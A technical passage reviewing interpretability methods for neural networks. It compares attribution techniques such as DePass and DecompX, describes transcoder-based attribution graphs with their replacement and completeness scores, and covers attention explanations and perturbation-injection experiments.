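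For units that aren't piecewise linear, Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as the unit's output minus its slope times its input. A squaring unit with input 2 has output 4 and slope 4, so the input contributes 8 and the implicit bias −4. Because the implicit bias is the remainder, the contributions sum exactly to the output for any network.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that scores for the input alone cannot both determine the output and stay constant wherever the network is locally linear. In their example, a function has slopes of 3 and 1 throughout one region. Integrated gradients assigns the two inputs scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), which reverses their order even though the slopes are the same.

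The full gradient is one of many exact splits. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that the backward pass can stop at any layer. The output is then the sum of that layer's activity and the biases above it, each weighted by its gradient. In one image classifier, the score of 23.7 for a picture of a gazelle can be split into the weighted activity at layer 6 and the weighted biases of layers 7 to 16, or split in the same way at another layer.

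She also tested whether completeness improves an explanation. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the biases mattered so much that the activity terms of many layers summed to a negative number for the gazelle, although its score was 18.3. She then removed the biases and retrained the network, which recovered more than 99% of its performance and made the activity terms of every layer sum to exactly the class score. The signed maps of evidence became more accurate, but the best maps of important image regions did not improve, and she concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

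### Carrying each token's part forward

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, applied the idea of splitting the state to transformers that classify text, with one part for each input token. Earlier methods reduced each layer to a table of how much every token influenced every other and multiplied the tables together. DecompX keeps the parts as vectors all the way to the classifier, using four rules:

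- Attention weights stay at their values from the run, so a head moves each part as it moves the whole state.
- Normalisation divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole state.
- An activation function becomes multiplication by its output divided by its input, with the same factor for every part.
- Each bias is divided among the tokens according to how strongly their parts align with it, in either direction.

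The last rule removes the biases as separate sources, so the tokens' scores alone add up to the class score.

A BERT model classified film-review sentences with 92.89% accuracy. Keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest reduced this by 2.64%, compared with 7.34% for the next best method that splits vectors and 15.6% for the best gradient method. Leaving the MLPs or the final classifier out of the decomposition made the rankings much worse. Leaving out the biases made little difference to the rankings, although the scores then no longer add up to the output.

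### DePass, step by step

DePass, the method of Hong and colleagues from October 2025, extends this to models that generate text and lets the researcher choose the parts. It first writes the hidden state at every position as a sum of M vectors:

x_i = x_i,1 + x_i,2 + … + x_i,M.

For input tokens, part m is the token's embedding at position m and zero everywhere else. For attention heads, the split starts at a chosen layer, with one part for what each head wrote there and one for the rest of the stream. For a subspace, one part is the projection onto it and the other is the remainder. The parts then go through each layer as follows:

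1. The normalisation divides every part by the root mean square of the whole state, not of the part.
2. Each head keeps its attention weights from the original run. It applies the same weights and the same matrices to every part, and adds the results to the corresponding parts of the stream.
3. Each MLP neuron keeps its activation from the original run and writes the same vector as before. DePass takes the inner product of each part with the neuron's input weights, applies a softmax to these products across the parts, and divides the neuron's vector in the resulting proportions.
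4. After the last layer, the inner product of each part with the unembedding direction gives its contribution to the logit.

The parts add up to the true state after every step. The first two steps are linear once the scale and the attention weights are fixed, so transforming the parts separately and then adding them gives the same result as transforming their sum. The third step preserves the total because the softmax proportions add up to 1, as the proportions in any other exact rule must.

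Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when its input is 1, the sum of 2 from the review's words, −1 from the reviewer's name and 0 from a third part. Hong and colleagues compared three ways to divide such an output among those parts, using factual questions and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

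| Rule for dividing a neuron's output | Words | Name | Third part | Change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 80.8% |
| Subtract the minimum, then divide by the sum | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 64.8% |
| In proportion to the input, as in DecompX | 2 | −1 | 0 | 59.4% |

The softmax rule found the most important tokens and did best when the test kept only the top tokens. These results are a good reason to prefer it, and exactness alone can't provide that kind of evidence. Its shares are still odd, because the name contributed negatively to the neuron but gets a small positive share, and the third part contributed nothing but gets a larger share than the name. Hong and colleagues describe the rule's origin as heuristic.

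The softmax also makes the shares depend on how finely the input is divided. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the tokens "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When Hong and colleagues treated them as one part from the start, the word scored 6.38. The total stayed at about 26.2, with the difference going to the other words. Under the proportional rule, merging two parts would add their scores.

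### How well the parts track behaviour

In their main test of usefulness, Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a factual question. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the hidden states, used DePass to find which input tokens produced the untruthful signal, and masked those tokens. The comparison method, TACS, masked the same number of tokens but chose those whose own hidden states looked untruthful.

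| Model, on the CounterFact questions | No statement | False statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The advantage makes sense if a false claim enters at one token and later tokens only carry it. But on a second set of questions, TACS did better in both Qwen models.

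Hong and colleagues also split by subspace. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they separated the directions that identify a text's language from the rest, carried both parts to the output and decoded each one. When the prompt asked for the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the language part gave "the" and "not" for the English prompt, and "nicht" and "keine" for the German one. The other part gave words such as "Dutch" and "Holland" whichever language the prompt was in. DePass can also divide the activation of a sparse autoencoder's feature among tokens, and attribution graphs trace this link between tokens and features too. A feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass credited 16.5 to the earlier word "climate" and 0.6 to "change", with negative contributions from other tokens.

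An outside comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to DePass. It measured the average probability Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer when only the top-ranked tokens were kept, then when only those were removed, and subtracted the second from the first. On factual prompts DePass scored 16.3, against 8.6 for a random ranking. On film reviews it scored −15.8, below the random ranking's 1.5 and every other method in the comparison. This is a reason to doubt DePass on the review with a reviewer's name. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that reviews are harder because the sentiment is spread over many tokens.

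Their own method scored 28.1 and 30.2 on the same two tests, making it more accurate than DePass in this comparison. It carries the output direction backward through a frozen network and gives half the weight to the paths that control attention and neuron activations, which DePass treats as fixed. Unlike DePass's scores, its scores don't add up to the logit. About 2.3% is lost at each layer because its approximation of the softmax leaves out a constant.

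Working backward also saves time when the text is long. On passages with questions, DePass took 5,452 seconds, about as long as activation patching, while the backward method took 129 seconds. DePass is fast when there are many components and the prompt is short. In Hong and colleagues' test, it scored the 11,008 neurons of one layer in 7 seconds, while ablation took 321 seconds.

### Crediting what a component wrote

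DePass freezes the attention weights, so it can't credit a token for drawing a head's attention. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) includes this influence. It treats attention and MLPs as the same operation, which selects entries and adds up their values. The entries are token positions selected by attention weights in an attention head, and neurons selected by their activations in an MLP.

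Credit starts as each component's direct logit attribution and moves backward in two steps. The first step divides a component's credit among its entries. At the output, an entry's share is its contribution to the component's write along the logit direction. Further back in the network, the vector the component wrote takes the place of the logit direction, and each entry gets credit for its projection onto that vector. The second step divides an entry's credit among the earlier components that built it. For a head, a third goes to the components that shaped the query, a third to those that shaped the key, and a third to those that supplied the value.

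The projection matters because heads often put a large weight on the first token of a text, called an attention sink, although its value vector adds almost nothing. If a head gives weight 0.9 to a first token with value 0.01 and weight 0.1 to a name with value 2, it writes 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209. Splitting credit in proportion to attention weight gives the first token 90%, although it contributes only about 4% of what the head writes. DePass avoids this error in attention too, because it carries the weighted value vectors themselves.

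Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested the two rules in GPT-2 small on 50 prompts from each of three sources.

| | Ordinary text | Factual prompts | Name completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token's share of positive credit, by selection weight | 9.2% | 22.3% | 28.9% |
| First token's share, by projection | 6.5% | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Prompts where the first token ranks top, by selection weight | 4% | 18% | 32% |
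| Prompts where the first token ranks top, by projection | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The projection rule keeps the sink from receiving the most credit, but on the name task this token, which has almost no content, still receives nearly a fifth of the positive credit.

When positive and negative shares nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes each share very large, and over many layers these shares outweigh everything else. Chen, Plaat and van Stein therefore keep the divisor above a fraction of the shares' total size. They deliberately give up exactness, since some credit is lost. In a test on 15 prompts, removing highly ranked tokens hurt the prediction more than removing low-ranked ones on every prompt when they used this minimum. When they left it out so that the credit added up exactly, this held on only 53% of prompts, about the rate of chance. The difference is large, although the sample is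 small.

### Contribution without a comparison

Direct logit attribution needs few conventions. Given the final scale, it is a fact about the run that a head's output contributed 0.4 to the logit difference. DePass and the lookup method trace contributions further back and need more rules, but they also describe the computation that took place, and their scores often agree with experiments. Jantsch and colleagues compared their backward scores with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the name task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 heads ranked in the top 20 by both methods.

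The name task also shows that a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 small received a great deal of credit. They then ran the method on matched prompts in which no name repeats, so the model has nothing to work out. On these prompts, components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier patching experiments had identified as part of the mechanism appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but the results for the first-layer components hardly changed. The first-layer components behaved like a bias, contributing to every prompt regardless of the task, and the scores from a single run would not have distinguished them from task-specific components.

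A single run also doesn't show what a component prevented. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from the review's words and −3 from the reviewer's name. Its input is −1, so it outputs 0, and each of DePass's three rules divides that 0 among the parts. Without the name, the neuron would output 2, but the exact inventory has no entry for the name at this neuron.

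## Attribution graphs: features and reconstruction errors as sources

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and knowing that a neuron raised the logit difference doesn't help much if nobody can tell what it responds to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore divides a run among features instead of neurons, which produces an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are input tokens, features and output logits, and each edge has a number for how much one node contributes to a later one. The edges into a node add up exactly to its value only because the graph also has nodes for what the features fail to reproduce.

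### Transcoders

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder describe what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's pre-activation is the inner product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. Under a rule known as JumpReLU, the activation equals the pre-activation if that exceeds a learned threshold, and is zero otherwise. The feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the predicted output. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active at any token.

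Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. If a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k→l) contains their decoder vectors for layer l, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

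Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the graph because models often amplify the same information in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1.

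### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run by itself but only roughly copies the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. An error at one layer also changes what later layers receive, so errors can compound.

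To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model from one run of the original:

1. They save the run's attention patterns, normalisation denominators, and MLP inputs and outputs.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values.
4. At every layer and token position, they add the reconstruction error e(l) = y(l) − ŷ(l) as a constant vector, where y(l) is the true MLP output.

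With the reconstruction errors included, all activations and logits match the original model's. They would match however bad the transcoder was, because the errors make up for whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

### The weight of an edge

Let x(l) be the stream at all token positions just before the MLP of layer l. In the local replacement model,

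x(l+1) = T(l) [x(l) + Σ a_s d_s(l) + e(l)].

The sum runs over the active features, a_s is the activation of feature s, and d_s(l) is its decoder vector for layer l. T(l) combines the skip connection with the next layer's attention. With the attention patterns and denominators frozen, T(l) is a fixed matrix.

Unrolling this like the earlier linear recursions and taking the inner product with the encoder vector u_t of a later feature t splits t's pre-activation into one term for each earlier feature, error and input embedding. The term for feature s is the weight of the edge from s to t:

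A(s→t) = a_s Σ u_t · J(l→t) d_s(l).

The sum runs over the layers from the layer of s to the one before t, and J(l→t) is the product of the matrices T in between. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, uses the same three factors: decoder, frozen Jacobian and encoder. When the source is an error node, e(l) replaces the feature's write, and when the target is a logit, the unembedding direction replaces u_t. Carrying u_t backward with the adjoint gives every edge into t in one pass. The same sum works when each layer has its own transcoder, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

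Suppose a review contains the word "excellent", and a praise feature has activation 3 at that word. A feature for positive reviews at the last token receives input from the praise feature through a single attention head. The head gives "excellent" an attention weight of 0.25, and its matrices double the relevant part of what it copies. The edge from the praise feature to the positive-review feature is therefore 3 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5.

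In another review, the head might give "excellent" a weight of 0.1, which would make the edge 0.6. The active features and the errors would differ too. Even for the original review, the graph is linear only while the same features stay above their thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

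### Two scores on a small graph

The following graph extends the example to the whole logit difference of 1.7. The praise feature is at layer 1 and the positive-review feature at layer 2. Each row lists the edges into one node.

| Edges into | "excellent" | Name | Praise feature | Positive-review feature | Layer 1 error | Layer 2 error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise feature | 3 | 0 | | | | | 3 |
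| Positive-review feature | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | | 0.5 | | 1.5 |
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.7 |

The last row treats the features as sources, as direct logit attribution treats heads and MLPs. We can also trace the features' contributions back to their own inputs. The word "excellent" then contributes 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, the name −0.5, the layer 1 error 0.5 and the layer 2 error −0.4. These contributions again add up to 1.7. Here the features are part of transport, and only the input tokens and the errors are sources.

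Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts. Both first divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. The logit difference then gets 0.6 of its input from the positive-review feature, 0.24 from the praise feature and 0.16 from the layer 2 error. The positive-review feature gets 0.6 from the praise feature, 0.2 from the name and 0.2 from the layer 1 error.

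A node's influence on the output is the product of these shares along each path, summed over all paths. For the praise feature, this is 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6. All of the praise feature's input comes from "excellent", so that word's influence is also 0.6. The name and the layer 1 error each have an influence of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the layer 2 error has an influence of 0.16.

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the input tokens, here 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72. The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that does not come from errors and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

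(1 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.87.

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because a node whose input is mostly readable gets partial credit, whereas any path that starts at an error counts fully against the replacement score.

The sum is exact whatever the two scores are, so neither score tests it. In the signed sum, the two errors nearly cancel and together contribute only 0.1 of the 1.7. Their combined influence in the replacement score is 0.28, which is a better measure of how much the graph leaves unexplained.

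Absolute values can also make a graph look better than it is. Suppose two features with edges of 2.5 and −1 replaced the positive-review feature. The output and the layer 2 error would stay the same, but the error's share of the direct input would fall from 0.16 to 0.09, because the two features' absolute values are added separately, whereas contributions within an error node cancel before its absolute value is taken.

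### Scores in current models

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored the resulting attribution graphs on 100 prompts. They compared rules for choosing the active features. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 features with the highest scores in each layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the top 360 across all layers together.

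| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best rule, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at reconstruction errors. JumpReLU also scores higher than Per-Layer TopK despite reconstructing the MLP outputs less well. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more interpretable paths for influence. The scores are therefore hard to compare between transcoders that use different numbers of features.

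Researchers rarely read a whole graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with the least influence and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With their default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

The size of attribution graphs is a bigger problem in long conversations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a whole turn, so that each node represents a feature in a turn instead of at a token. For ten turns totaling 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 active features, this reduces the number of candidate nodes from 128,000 to about 5,000. They also tried a nested autoencoder,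 in which half of the features learn to reconstruct the average and all of them together learn to reconstruct each token's activation.

On 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the nested autoencoder had the highest completeness and replacement scores, the ordinary autoencoder came second, and the turn-averaged one had the lowest. The nested autoencoder reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse than the ordinary one (error 0.167 against 0.162), so here too the scores didn't follow reconstruction quality.

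Der and colleagues also tested the edges by adding a small vector along one feature's decoder direction throughout a turn and measuring how the pre-activation of a later feature changed. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, the direction of the change almost always matched the graph's prediction. The correlation between edge weights and measured effects was weaker in longer conversations, even though both scores indicated that those graphs were more complete.

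### Sources that nobody can read

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody knows what its vector represents. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal features could not be traced to a particular part of the request. The transcoder's reconstruction was probably poor because the text was so unlike its training data. This limits the method on unusual prompts, which are often the ones that need explaining.

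Errors are largest in the middle of the network. With Per-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues found that 5–12% of the variance was unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer image model. The best transcoder explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

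Adding features reduces the unexplained variance, but slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced it by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many features.

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids reconstruction errors. *ADAG* (2026) does this with a linearised version of the model, in which the activations at any layer, each multiplied by its gradient, add up exactly to the logit. But the neurons are hard to interpret, so *ADAG* groups them and automatically generates descriptions of the groups. When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons above an activation threshold, the features did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction.

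### Where a source appears to arise

A cross-layer transcoder can also place a source at the wrong layer, because it is trained to reproduce every layer's MLP output but isn't required to use features from that layer. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, an average of only 0.90 features were active at the last layer, compared with 13.8 at layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct. The transcoder built its last-layer output largely from features at earlier layers. The graph can therefore show a layer 3 feature as the source of output that the original model computes in its last layer.

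The Copenhagen prompt is a possible example. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph contains none of this. If the original model does build up the signal over several layers, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about where the buildup happens. Per-layer transcoders avoid this problem, but on another example prompt their replacement score was only 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder. Completeness was almost the same (0.78 against 0.80).

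Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the division among layers by removing terms. Keeping only the four layers with the largest contributions to the final representation recovered the image model's accuracy, and removing the largest contribution reduced accuracy substantially. This is good evidence that those terms matter for the output, but it doesn't show whether the original model computed them at the layers where the transcoder put them.

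Experiments on the original model provide a more direct check. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graph assigned. They also made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original. The resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders were worse at predicting the size of the changes.

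Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because a direct edge is a product of fixed vectors and matrices, and changing the edge's source feature while holding attention fixed repeats nearly the same multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the indirect effects occur, for example whether suppressing feature A lowers C through B.

### Why the model attended where it did

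Like DePass, an attribution graph can't show the effect a token has by changing where a head attends. In the toy graph, the name contributes −0.5. Suppose the name also lowers the head's attention weight on "excellent" from 0.4 to 0.25. Without the name, the edge from the praise feature would be 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 instead of 1.5, so the name lowers the logit difference by another 0.9. The graph omits this larger effect. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal it either.

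Treating attention as constant sometimes leaves out everything of interest. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves to future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

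A partial repair is to explain the attention scores themselves. A score is the inner product of a query and a key, and both are approximately sums over features. Multiplying them out gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ a_i a_j (W_Q d_i) · (W_K d_j) + terms with errors.

Feature i is at the token that attends, feature j is at the token it attends to, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For "Aunt Sally", a large term would pair a feature for "this word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". Each term is an interaction between two features, so dividing it between them would again require a convention. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each head and pair of tokens. The sum also explains only the score, but the attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores too.

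*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added such explanations to attribution graphs four months after the original method. A later analysis on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, applied the pairwise sum to a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. One of the features in the strongest interactions was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

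In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable, low-dimensional components. An attention score is high when the features of a query and a key align within one of these components.

Researchers can also replace the attention layers, as transcoders replace MLPs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University does this in what it calls complete replacement models, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe trying multitoken transcoders, which give each feature its own attention pattern by combining the patterns of the original heads. Because these transcoders use the original patterns, those patterns still need a separate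 explanation.

A more drastic approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections disappear. Across ten graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. These graphs are easier to study, but they describe the retrained model and may not be true of the original.

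### Features that switch on or off

In the example at the end of the previous section, a reviewer's name turned off a neuron, so the name received no credit for that effect. Attribution graphs have the same gap, because they include only active features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. To find them, the researchers had to run the model on a second question, about the invented "Michael Batkin", and compare the two.

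The fixed set of active features also limits what a graph can predict when someone changes the model's activations. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this with pairs of sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers. The main test used the small language model Pythia-70M and autoencoders that keep the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features at each token. Li set one feature to zero at the earlier layer and compared the actual changes in the later layer's features with the graph's prediction. The graph's median error, measured as the size of the mistake divided by the size of the actual change, was 0.739. Predicting no change would score 1.

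Most of the error came from features that entered or left the top 16. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention adds 0.2 to the third score, the third feature jumps from 0 to 3.1 and the second drops from 3 to 0. The graph predicts no change, because the only score that moved belonged to an inactive feature. In Pythia-70M, removing one feature changed which features were in the top 16 in 84% of cases.

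Li's repair, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, active or not, and then selects the top 16 features again. This reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The original graph's error was only 0.017 when Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it. Its error from removing a feature was 0.075 when Li used autoencoders that keep every positive score, so that features switch on gradually.

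Li measured autoencoders, not transcoders, so the numbers don't carry over directly to Anthropic's graphs, and they don't cover JumpReLU or the activation rule in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder. With JumpReLU, activations also jump when a feature crosses its threshold, but the number of active features isn't fixed. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder fixes that number across all 36 layers. A rise in a late feature's score can therefore switch off an early feature, even though nothing at a late layer of the original model can affect an earlier layer at the same token.

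The margin graph predicted the features better than the original graph but predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li wrote each graph's predicted features back into Pythia-70M and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong form of a verb. The average error in predicting the intervention's true effect was 0.146 for the original graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect.

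When one feature replaces another, the decoded change is larger than the change in the model's own activation. Across the five public pairs of autoencoders that use a fixed number of features, the typical change from features entering and leaving was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large. In the actual model, the reconstruction error shifts at the same time and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so the excess reached the output.

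The same omission causes a larger error over two steps. When Li predicted the features at a middle layer, decoded them and carried the result to the next layer, the error was 0.884 with the original graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Carrying the change through both layers in the residual stream, without decoding features in between, gave an error of 0.053. The residual stream retains the change in the reconstruction error, but an attribution graph can't represent that change because its error nodes have no incoming edges.

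## Experiments that inject a perturbation and follow it

A transcoder can place a source at the wrong layer of an attribution graph. Experimenters avoid this uncertainty by making the source themselves. They add a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, run the rest of the model, and subtract the activations of an unmodified run. The difference at later layers is the injected perturbation after transport.

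### Patching as source insertion

Activation patching is an experiment of this kind, where the source is the difference between the saved activation and the original. When the patch covers only one head's output or one direction, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez project the difference onto that part. They tested this in GPT-2-type models, mainly with a prompt that listed countries and capitals and ended in "The capital of Spain is". They measured the output as the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London".

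The experiment added a vector εp to the stream at one layer and position, where p is a unit vector and ε sets the size. If a is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the stream at that layer and position, linear transport predicts that the logit difference will change by ε a · p.

Two errors measure how far the effects depart from linearity. The linearity error is the gap between the actual change and the linear prediction, divided by the size of the prediction. The superposition error compares the effect of injecting two vectors together with the sum of their separate effects. If two vectors change the logit difference by 0.3 and 0.2 separately but by 0.6 together, the error is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2.

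At layer 7 and the last token, both errors stayed mostly below 0.2 across the range of sizes that Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested. That is accurate enough to find the sites with large effects, but not to rank two sites with similar effects. The superposition test was also slightly stricter than it looks, because the sum of two nearly perpendicular unit vectors is about 1.4 times as long as either one.

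Larger perturbations produced larger errors, but the size at which linearity broke down varied by site. At some sites the measured effect stayed close to the linear prediction, while at others it curved away strongly. Relative errors were also high for some very small perturbations, mainly because dividing by a tiny effect magnifies any discrepancy.

The gradients were large at only a few combinations of layer and token, so an experimenter could use them to choose where to patch. The Jacobian between two sites was harder to simplify because its strength was spread over many entries, and keeping only the largest would lose much of the transport.

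### Handing a difference on at a middle layer

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also tested whether transport can be split into two stages at a middle layer. They injected a vector, took the resulting difference at the middle layer, added it to a fresh run at that layer, and compared what the later layers did in the two cases. The mismatch was smallest for perturbations of intermediate size and grew for large ones.

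This test can fail only if the re-injected difference is an approximation. The streams at all token positions after the middle layer determine everything that later layers compute, so adding back the complete measured difference recreates the original perturbed run exactly, however nonlinear the model is. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez therefore specify re-injecting the first-order response.

Starting from a state of 2, the squaring and tripling layers from the earlier three-layer network turn a perturbation of 0.1 into 0.41 and then 1.23. Re-injecting the 0.41 gives 1.23 again, while re-injecting the first-order response of 0.4 gives 1.2, an error of about 2%. With a perturbation of 1, the true differences are 5 and 15. Re-injecting the 5 still gives 15, but the first-order response of 4 gives 12, an error of 20%. The test therefore measures how nonlinear the layers before the hand-off are,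 and a small error isn't separate evidence that the model passes information along in stages.

### Differences between prompts as sources

The source can also be a naturally arising difference between two runs. For 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez subtracted the first prompt's stream from the second's at the last token and injected the difference into the first prompt's run. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the gradient predicted the shift from "Madrid" towards "Paris" well. In GPT-2 medium, the injection usually gave the new answer nearly the same rank as it had on its own prompt.

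Injecting the difference at early layers had little effect, and the effect rose sharply near the end of both networks. The two prompts differ at the country's token, and the stream at the last token contains no difference until attention has copied one to it. An early injection at the last token therefore adds almost nothing, so these results don't show that the models work out the capital only near the end.

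### Carried features and recomputed features

Injection follows one source at a time. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, estimate transport for many features at once from ordinary runs. They save the stream at layer l and again k layers later, always at the same token position, and use regularised linear regression to find a matrix T and a constant vector b such that

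h(l+k) ≈ T h(l) + b.

They then test the fit on individual features, taking each feature's direction from a sparse autoencoder at the later layer and comparing the true and predicted streams along it. A close match means the feature was already linearly available at the earlier layer, so they count it as carried. A poor match suggests that the layers in between computed it.

For example, the later layer might have a feature that is active only when a review is favourable and its author is famous. If each of these is true half the time, independently of the other, the best linear prediction from the two separate facts still explains two thirds of the feature's variance. So a feature that didn't exist earlier can be predicted moderately well. Szablewski and Masiak use a much stricter standard, describing features as successfully transported only when more than 95% of their variance is explained.

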